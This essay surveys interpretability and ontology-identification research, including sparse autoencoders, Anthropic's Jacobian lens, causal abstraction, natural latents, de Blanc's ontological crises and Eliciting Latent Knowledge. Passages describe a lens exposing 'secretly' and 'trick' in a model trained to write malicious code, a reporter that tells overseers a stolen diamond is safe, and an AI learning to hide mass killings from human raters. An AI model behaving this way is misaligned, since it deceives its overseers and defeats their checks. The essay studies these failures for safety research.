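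One puzzle illustrates how unfamiliar the concepts were. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces, with no immediate gain. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved, and White would be losing otherwise. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster missed the combination and described a related plan as "not natural".

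The study is therefore modest evidence that people can learn some concepts they didn't have before. But a grandmaster who has learned to find the moves for this concept couldn't necessarily write down a rule for when it applies. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common, and they warn that their description of it may be incomplete. The concepts had also passed a test of how easily another network could learn them, so the study provides little evidence about whether people could learn the many candidates that failed.

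### Lists of features that change with the tool

Chess researchers could check a concept by seeing whether it led to good moves. Language models deal with so many subjects that nobody can list in advance the concepts to test for. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to try to produce the list automatically.

The method assumes that a model's internal state x is roughly a sum of many directions, of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder first computes n feature values from x, usually with n much larger than the number of entries in x:

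f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then tries to rebuild the state as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and c is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards using few features. The set of learned directions is called a dictionary, and n is its size. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

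A dictionary's contents depend on the size somebody chooses for it, though some researchers hoped that a good enough dictionary would contain the model's true basic concepts. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger explain in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) that a concept with one feature in a small dictionary may have several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, the larger dictionary might have separate features for cold kitchens and cold bedrooms instead of one for cold rooms.

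A larger dictionary does not necessarily get closer to the basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small dictionaries miss some information, while features in large ones often break down into combinations of simpler ones. In their best-known example, a feature for Einstein breaks down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. People use all four concepts, but the method doesn't determine which level of detail, if any, the model works with.

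The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Features varied less between seeds in autoencoders trained with the penalty shown above than in a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

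The Columbia researchers' program also found different variables when they restarted it on videos of a pendulum, but each of those runs trained a new network. The language model stayed the same between runs, so the differences must come from the tool. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down a model's internal states, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

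The instability may arise partly because some concepts need more than one direction. Zaghw and colleagues cite image research in which concepts typically occupied two to four dimensions. If a concept fills a plane, a dictionary of single directions has to divide the plane among several directions, and many divisions work equally well.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say particular words, either immediately or later. Each state can be named after its word, so researchers don't have to invent a name.

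Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the internal numbers h at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand passages of text to get a matrix J for each layer. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Multiplying Jh by the matrix W that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into words gives

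lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the words at the top. (The vocabulary actually consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the answer. In other tests, it showed that a model had detected a bug in a program or identified a protein's function from its sequence. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake", and removing the corresponding directions could lead the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

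Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once, so the researchers define the "J-space" as the set of states that combining a few of them can produce. Different parts of the model can use the J-space's contents for different purposes. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

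Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, which means only that the model is not ready to put them into words. They may include features people already have names for, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line in characters. The lens can't show whether people could name a given feature.

The lens can also make a network look more familiar than it is. Its output is a list of words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that no word fits would appear as a few loosely related words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token and captures the workspace approximately and incompletely. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The method seems well suited to detecting deception in a model's reasoning, but a person who read only these words would miss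 most of what the model computes.

### Matching a network to a readable model

These methods attach names to directions, but a named direction may not play the causal role people expect. Researchers test this with *causal abstraction*, which compares the effects of interventions inside a network with the effects of matching interventions in a simpler model that people can read.

Suppose a network predicts whether the heater in a house will come on, given the room temperature E and the thermostat setting S. A readable model might compute the gap G = S − E and predict that the heater will come on if G is positive. On one evening, E is 17 and S is 20, so G is 3 and the heater comes on. On another, E is 21 and S is 19, so G is −2 and the heater stays off. To test whether the network computes the gap, researchers run it on both evenings, copy the activations thought to store G from the second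 run into the first, and let the first run continue. With G changed to −2, the readable model predicts that the heater will stay off. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the readable model's.

The network can store G across several neurons. Distributed alignment search, as Zaghw and colleagues describe it, looks for a rotation of the network's internal numbers that puts each variable of the readable model in its own group of coordinates. The search uses rotations, which are linear, because researchers often assume that networks store concepts linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and a non-linear map might find variables that a rotation misses.

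But a map with no restrictions can find variables that aren't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions some map will match any network to any algorithm perfectly. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs leave the network in different internal states and that suitable internal states can produce every output. A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table, assigning each internal state whatever value of G the readable model needs. When someone changes G, the map selects an internal state that happens to lead to the output the readable model predicts. The match can therefore be perfect even when the map, rather than the network, computes G.

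They also showed this in practice with language models that had random weights and could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their maps still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on this task.

So a successful match is evidence about the network only if the map is simple enough, and nobody has a principled rule for how simple that is. Allowing only linear maps is a reasonable convention, because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output and can easily use a linear variable. However, the convention can rule out the variables people started with. Under it, colours don't count as variables in Othello-GPT but "mine" and "yours" do, although the two descriptions carry the same information once you know whose turn it is.

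Testing a map on an untrained network is a useful safeguard. If it works just as well on random weights, its success is not evidence of what training has produced. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes passed such a test because they did badly on an untrained Othello-GPT.

### Which recodings keep a block's causal meaning

In October 2026, Zaghw and colleagues examined whether a good match between a readable model and one network still holds for another network, whose coordinates may differ. They start from a network whose learned features fall into separate blocks. Each block determines one concept in the readable model, and setting the whole block corresponds to setting that concept.

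Suppose a second network stores the same information in recoded form, y = T(x), where T is invertible. They prove which recodings preserve every readable model built on these blocks. T can recode the features within each block in any invertible way and then rearrange the features, as long as researchers track where each block's features went. Any other recoding breaks at least one such model, because a concept then depends on features from several blocks or because setting the concept no longer means setting one block to a fixed value. A recoding that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular readable model if the mixed terms cancel.

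Their example of an unsafe recoding uses two yes-or-no variables, with

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂),

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. Although Zaghw and colleagues don't mention Othello, this is exactly the relation between a disc's colour and its owner. Let x₁ be 1 for a black disc and x₂ be 1 on Black's turn. Then x₁ ⊕ x₂ is 0 for "mine" and 1 for "yours". Making the disc white sets x₁ to 0, but in the new variables it means "yours" on Black's turn and "mine" on White's. No fixed value of the new variable means "white".

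Someone who knows whose turn it is can still make the right edit. But if a network stored only each disc's owner and whose turn it was, the squares' colours could not each have a separate block, because they would all depend on the same record of the turn. So even a recoding that a player would understand at once can leave concepts without blocks of their own.

The theorem suggests that some of the instability of sparse autoencoders is harmless. If two dictionaries divide the same block differently, people can ignore the differences as long as they treat the block as a unit. Differences that mix blocks are more serious. Nobody has yet shown which kind is more common in language models.

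Zaghw and colleagues tested their idea only on synthetic data. They trained one reference network and ten others whose design matched the way they had generated the data, with two blocks of two features each. They excluded six of the ten because they didn't reconstruct the data accurately enough. They then worked out how to change a concept in the reference network and transferred that edit to the remaining four. The edited outputs were close to the correct ones, with a normalized squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the networks reconstructed unedited data.

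Even in this simple case, the researchers needed examples labelled with the concepts' true values to learn which block held which concept. The theorem likewise takes the blocks, the readable model and the match between them as given. Zaghw and colleagues leave open how to find them in a real network.

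## Natural latents and when one model's variables translate into another's

Zaghw and colleagues assumed that somebody had already matched one network's features to the concepts in a readable model. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has studied the more basic question of when such a match must exist, however strange the other model's variables are. He and David Lorell proved a theorem that answers it for variables whose values leave enough evidence in separate parts of the data.

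### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of a broader conjecture of Wentworth's, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, summarizes it as the view that the world has fairly low-dimensional summaries, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. Wentworth divides it into three claims:

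- *Abstractability:* a short summary of a system contains nearly everything about it that matters far away.
- *Convergence:* many different kinds of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.
- *Human compatibility:* these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

A full description of a spinning gear, for example, would list the velocity of every atom. The random part of those velocities hardly affects anything a metre away, but the speed of rotation does, and anyone can estimate that speed by measuring any small patch of the gear.

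One of these claims could be true and another false, since the world might allow short summaries even if different learners find different ones, and machines might converge on summaries that people don't use. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, pointed out that the hypothesis also includes an easily missed claim, that the natural summaries are roughly discrete. If ω is the gear's speed of rotation and T its temperature, a learner can work out both from any patch of the gear, but it can also work out ω²T and infinitely many other combinations. So the hypothesis needs a reason why learners would store ω and T instead.

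Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite how quickly children learn words as evidence for convergence. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", so a child who learns the word from a few examples must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. This is good evidence that people share a short list of possible meanings, but weaker evidence about machines, because people also share a brain design. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the similarity of separately trained networks, which is evidence of shared structure but not of shared variables.

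### Mediation and redundancy

In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same data, which has at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts but explain the data with different latent variables. The question is when Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent variable Bob uses, that hers is a function of his.

The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable Λ has *mediation* if the parts are independent once its value is known:

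P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

It has *redundancy* if each part alone is enough to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. You can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, and once you know it, the detailed state of one region gives you almost no further information about the other.

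Other variables can have one property without the other. A variable that only tells us whether the gas is above 50 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the regions also share more precise information about the temperature. The temperature together with the position of one molecule in the first region mediates but isn't redundant, because nobody could work out that position from the second region.

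### Why any mediator contains the redundant information

Suppose Λ mediates and another variable, R, is redundant. Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability that R equals a particular value r. Computing R from X₁ always gives the same result as computing it from X₂, so both results are r with probability p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so both results are r with probability p × p. Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1. This holds for every r, so R is a function of Λ.

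Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable mediates, meaning that it explains everything the two parts have in common. Anyone who knows it can then, in principle, calculate every redundant variable of Alice's. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can calculate the other's, so the two variables contain the same information. For an ideal gas whose pressure can also vary, one model might store temperature and pressure while another stores temperature and density. The difference is harmless because any two of these quantities determine the third.

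They also prove the converse, that Alice has a guarantee only if her latent variable is redundant. The assumptions allow Bob to use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂.

In this sense, no weaker general condition is enough. This result depends on allowing Bob to be a very odd agent who explains two regions of gas by memorizing every molecule in one of them. If real learners never do this, a weaker condition might be enough for them.

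The converse assumes that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise a constant would qualify, since it is a function of anything. But when people look for their own concepts in a machine's model, the machine's latent variables have to mediate, while the people's concepts need only be redundant.

### How errors add up

Real variables usually have these properties only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(R | X₁) is the average uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁. Suppose it is at most ε_red for each part, and that X₁ and X₂ still share ε_med bits of information when Λ is known. Then

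H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see why, write I for the information that one variable gives about another. The uncertainty about R when Λ is known splits into what X₁ would resolve and what it would not:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most ε_red. The other is at most ε_med + ε_red, because any information X₁ gives about R is either shared with X₂ or concerns what X₂ leaves undetermined about R.

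### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and she flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The share of heads in either batch estimates the bias p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is at most 0.016. Each batch therefore nearly determines the bias, which makes the bias an approximate natural latent.

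With batches of three flips, the standard error can be as large as 0.29. Three flips can hardly distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so the bias is not even approximately a natural latent over such small batches.

Even 1,000 flips can't reveal the bias exactly, so in practice it has to be rounded, and rounding weakens mediation. Suppose you know only that the bias is 0.6 to the nearest tenth. If the first batch has 640 heads, the second will probably have more than 600 too, so the two batches are not quite independent given the rounded bias.

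Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler redundant variable, namely whether the first batch contains more heads or more tails. The table gives their figures for batches of 1,000 and the result of the same calculation for batches of three.

| | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both batches have the same majority | 98% | 74% |
| Uncertainty about the first majority after seeing the second batch | 0.058 bits | 0.77 bits |
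| Theorem's bound on the uncertainty after learning the bias | 0.12 bits | 1.54 bits |

The majority has only two possible values, so its uncertainty can never exceed one bit. The bound for batches of three is higher than that, so it rules nothing out. A more careful calculation halves both bounds, but the bound for batches of three is then 0.77 bits, which is still most of the possible uncertainty.

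Two single flips have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal only if both are constant. A constant does not mediate between the flips, because they are correlated when the bias is unknown. More generally, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent given that quantity.

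How the data are grouped therefore matters a lot. Wentworth and Lorell recommend a few large groups over many small ones, partly because their error bound grows with the number of groups.

### What a translation leaves out

The theorem rules out some mismatches between a machine's variables and people's, but the machine's variables can still be a recoding of people's. Suppose two thermal cameras each see both rooms of the two-room house. To the precision of the cameras, the two room temperatures together are a natural latent between the pictures, and so are the machine's two variables, the mean and difference of those temperatures. The household can convert one pair into the other, as the theorem guarantees, but the machine still has no variable for the kitchen's temperature alone.

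To single out the kitchen temperature, Alice and Bob would have to consider data whose parts have only that temperature in common, such as the readings of two thermometers in the kitchen. If the parts were the readings of two thermometers in the hall that respond equally to both rooms, the mean of the two rooms' temperatures would stand out just as clearly. The choice of parts plays much the same role as the anchor features that Moran and Aragam describe.

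Natural latents also need not correspond under interventions, because both conditions concern only what the agents expect to observe. If a boiler has always kept the two rooms at the same temperature, each room's temperature is a function of the other's, so the two are interchangeable under the theorem. If someone then opened the kitchen window, the temperatures would differ, and a translation based on the old pattern would be wrong for one of the rooms.

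### Who divides the data into parts

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review two years before this theorem, when one of the main results was Wentworth's "telephone theorem". It shows that in a long chain of variables, each affecting the next, information survives indefinitely only if it is eventually passed on perfectly. The reviewers thought the hypothesis plausible and important, but objected that useful summaries rarely have to survive that long. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone across the room even though it doesn't matter to someone in another galaxy.

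They also objected that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both close to position 1 or both close to position −1, with small independent errors. Either particle's position is enough to tell which case it is, so this information is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance is close to zero in both cases, so only the centre of mass distinguishes them, and the information is no longer redundant.

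Their third objection was that a model can contain information in a form nobody can use. Cryptographers have functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If f is such a function and never sends two inputs to the same output, a model that stores f(X) contains all the information in X, but nobody could recover X from it in practice.

Wentworth agreed with the objections about infinite chains and unusable encodings, and said he was working on both. He replied that the universe provides a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables, because causes act locally. He argued that it makes little sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant places, and that how each place is described on its own does not affect the information it contains. One critic answered that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even when the particles are far apart, and that many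 small local changes of description can add up to one that mixes distant places.

The 2025 theorem deals with the first objection, since it covers finite data and gives explicit errors. On the second, Wentworth and Lorell state that they assume the agents can agree on a way to divide the data. Locality makes this assumption plausible for gases and rooms, especially if the machine has sensors in much the same places as people do. It helps less with quantities such as gross domestic product and inflation, which, as Spirtes observed, don't occupy separate regions of space. The theorem does not address the third objection, because it proves that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists without showing that anyone could find or compute it.

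### Variables that the data never quite reveal

Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a looser kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. Each part alone must give all the information about the latent that both parts together would give, but neither has to determine its value. They endorsed a reader's example, in which the temperature affects whether your bathroom mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose both change at about the same temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, although you still don't know exactly what it is. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. Whether it is above or below the point where the mirror changes would be a natural latent of the ordinary, deterministic kind.

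The looser kind is easier to find, since researchers can search a data set for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. But it gives weaker guarantees about translation. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a comparably good deterministic one. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to improve the error bound. As they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw. (The translation theorem does not depend on it.)

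In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, developed with the help of language models and verified by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It shows that the deterministic errors add up to at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones, so a stochastic error of 0.001 bits could become a deterministic error of almost 1.8 bits. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell expects the true value to be around 2. Until someone proves a factor close to 2, the result will have little practical use for noisy data.

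### Would the things people value qualify?

People and machines will often disagree about what to expect, particularly if the machine is much better at predicting. The theorem requires agreement only about the parts of the data under discussion, so a machine could know far more about everything else. But the result can fail if they disagree even slightly about those parts, as was acknowledged in a discussion of the paper. Another version of the theorem, based on a different formal theory of prediction, still holds under small disagreements.

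Many everyday concepts fail the redundancy condition if the parts are too small. A single atom isn't enough to tell whether an animal is a dog or a cat, but a larger piece often is, because the animal's face, fur, bark and genes all indicate its species. Wentworth and Lorell suggest covering the general properties of dogs by using two large random samples of dogs as the parts, since each sample would give about the same averages. They accept that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts, and they have not yet found a satisfactory replacement.

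Some things that people care about leave little evidence. If the lodger's agreement to have the heating off at night left no trace in the machine's data, the theorem would guarantee nothing about it. A signed contract, a message to a friend and an extra blanket on the bed would each add a separate source from which to infer the agreement. Laws are also a favourable case, because an observer could work out most of them by watching different courts and police forces.

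The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for public, stable and well-recorded matters than for private ones such as consent or suffering. A person too frightened to object may leave the same records as one who agrees. In that case, the theorem could guarantee a translation for "raised no objection" but not for "agreed", even though people value actual agreement, not the mere absence of an objection.

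### Little evidence yet from trained networks

Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticized the lack of major experiments, given that Wentworth regards the hypothesis as largely empirical. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, and that his experiments were meant to guide the theory rather than to convince others. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper has worked examples but no test on a trained network. In the discussion of that paper, one of the two warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models was probably deeply confused about it.

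A network's internal numbers may not mediate, meaning that the parts of the data may not be independent given those numbers. Othello-GPT can look back at earlier moves, so its internal state at one move need not contain everything that the earlier and later moves have in common. The theorem guarantees that people's redundant variables can be recovered from a network's internal numbers only if those numbers mediate, so researchers would first have to check which ones, if any, do.

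In the El Niño study, even westerly winds at the equator were not enough to tell whether the sea-temperature map was in the El Niño state, so El Niño was not a natural latent between the wind and temperature maps. It might be a natural latent between two temperature maps from different weeks of the same season, because an episode usually lasts for months. A researcher who tested only the wind and temperature maps could wrongly conclude that El Niño is not a natural abstraction.

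## How a mismatch breaks a goal written in human terms

Suppose a jeweller tells a capable machine to make as many diamonds as possible. The jeweller's goal is a function V that gives a value to every state people might describe, in this case the number of diamonds in it. The machine predicts the results of its actions in its own model, whose states s belong to a different set S. To pursue the jeweller's goal it needs a translation τ, which turns each machine state into a state that people could describe. It can then choose the action a that maximizes

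E[V(τ(s)) | a],

the average value of the translated outcomes.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) builds such a translation into its formal account of what a person wants. The person's ontology λ takes a whole history ξ and returns the degree to which each feature ω is present in it. If R(ω) is how much the person likes that feature, the history's value is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) R(ω),

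summed over all the features. A machine with the right R and the wrong λ would misjudge histories even if people had stated their preferences perfectly.

### What each mismatch does to the translation

A mismatch does the least harm when the machine's variables are a recoding of people's. People might describe a block of carbon by its density at each point, and the machine by the strengths of the waves that add up to the same pattern. Both descriptions contain the same information, so τ reverses the recoding and the machine can count diamonds exactly. Somebody still has to find τ, because natural latents guarantee only that a translation exists.

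The machine's model can be too coarse to keep the distinction that V depends on. Suppose it records only how much carbon is in each place. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, so a gram of either gives the same s, and any τ that translates s as one of them will be wrong about the other. τ could instead return an average, such as "30% diamond", based on the carbon people have found so far. The average would be right only while the proportions stayed the same, and the machine's plans would probably change them, because graphite is much easier to make.

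If V depends on something with no counterpart in the machine's model, V(τ(s)) is undefined. A programmer could set it to zero by default. But then every state the machine rates as likely would have the same value, and its choices would depend on whichever unlikely states still had a nonzero value.

### Diamonds in a universe without basic atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, uses diamonds as its example because they seem easy to define. You measure the amount of diamond by counting every carbon atom that has covalent bonds with four other carbon atoms. But the machine's designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how the machine's model represents it.

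The second difficulty is easy to see in an idealized agent whose models are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensor readings. One of those programs might contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could put pictures in front of its camera.

Arbital illustrates the first difficulty with hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the machine to models made of basic atoms, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bound to. V counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Because every model has the same format, τ is trivial.

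The machine then observes the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, which no ordinary arrangement of basic atoms can explain. The simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, built from basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the machine's camera shows. The machine would therefore try to increase the number of diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Arbital does not predict what the machine would do in our universe, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

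The machine behaves the same way whether it gives every universe made of quarks zero probability or gives them all the same value. Either way, it acts as if only diamonds made of fundamental carbon counted.

A sensible person would redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. The redefinition still leaves choices open, such as whether carbon-14 should count. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal did not mention neutrons. Arbital compares this question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which mental abilities it shares with us.

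Choosing τ can therefore involve a value judgment. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the information for that judgment would come from if people had trained the translation only on answers to objective questions. The answer clearly matters for "person", though it hardly matters for carbon-14.

New physics is also a rather remote worry. According to Arbital, the problem will probably appear much earlier, when a machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A realistic machine would model a wing as a wing when it designs aircraft and as atoms when it does chemistry. V would have to keep its meaning at every level.

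### De Blanc's map from a new model to an old one

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a concrete method of rebinding for small models. The agent has an old model O₀, with a utility function U defined on it, and a more accurate new model O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)), which is the same composition as V(τ(s)). If the map is uncertain, φ(s) is a set of probabilities over old states, and the agent averages U using those probabilities.

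Each model has finitely many hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving between states after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both models have the same actions and sensors.

A good map should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back with a second map, ψ. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ together to minimize

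Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. (The last two terms follow the paper's verbal explanation, because its printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes do not fit.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search, rounded. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the old third square.

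| New square | Old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the result is what most people would want. The other goal is harder because the old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the longer corridor these are different squares. The map sends the agent to the one next to the right end, although nothing in the old utility function indicates that its author meant that.

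De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also uses only sensor readings and the effects of actions. Suppose the old model has one state in which a vault holds a diamond and another in which it holds a perfect fake, and the two never differ in sensor readings or in the effects of actions. Swapping the two states in φ and ψ leaves the sum unchanged, so the method cannot determine which new state should count as the diamond.

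### Values that refer to things nobody observes

People care about that difference anyway. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. The jeweller wants diamonds, not photographs of diamonds or a feeling of confidence about them. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though you may never be able to check.

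Some of these latent variables may not correspond to anything. A person might value the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine trying to help should do. Wentworth argues that a machine that plans with the person's model may predict badly, but if it uses a better model, the variables that matter to the person may be undefined. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, each of those variables corresponds to in the world or in another model.

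Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks which they prefer. People rank worlds low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they miss killings that the pictures don't show. The AI could then learn to prefer worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but they would have to foresee the consequences, and some actions might not fit their model of the world at all. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted a premodern thinker's model.

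A reviewer of Wentworth's post outlines a formal way to define such values. Someone first writes a loose model of the things people value, with rewards r on its states and much of its behaviour left unspecified. The machine then considers only detailed models that have a map ι into the loose one, and values a state s at r(ι(s)). This is de Blanc's composition, except that each detailed model must include its own map. Unlike Arbital's atomic models, the loose model could allow for physics that its author didn't know about. But Arbital's gigantic computer also fit the required format, so someone would need to check that the maps matched the intended meaning.

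### A reporter that answers as a person would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks whether a machine could learn τ from examples. In the paper's example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other devices. A network called the predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict the later footage. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the machine searches for actions that lead to good footage. A thief who puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera produces footage that looks perfect.

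If the predictor forecasts that footage because of the picture, its internal numbers must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second network, the reporter, which reads those numbers and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They consider training it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these right:

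- A *direct translator* computes the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as the answer.

When a theft is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people sometimes make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator fits those examples better.

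Better examples would help only up to a point. The vault's operator could stage thefts and supply the correct answers, and AI assistants could teach people more science. In each case, Christiano and colleagues describe a possible theft that relies on facts people still wouldn't understand. They also consider letting people adopt whichever model predicts the footage best. But that model might have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could use it to label only the footage.

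Researchers also try to penalize the human simulator directly. A penalty on complexity could backfire, because translating from a huge and unfamiliar model may take a longer program than imitating a person. A penalty on computing time could also backfire if the training questions are easy for a simulated person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* examines rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, but a reporter could get this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage.

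Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that no known method is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

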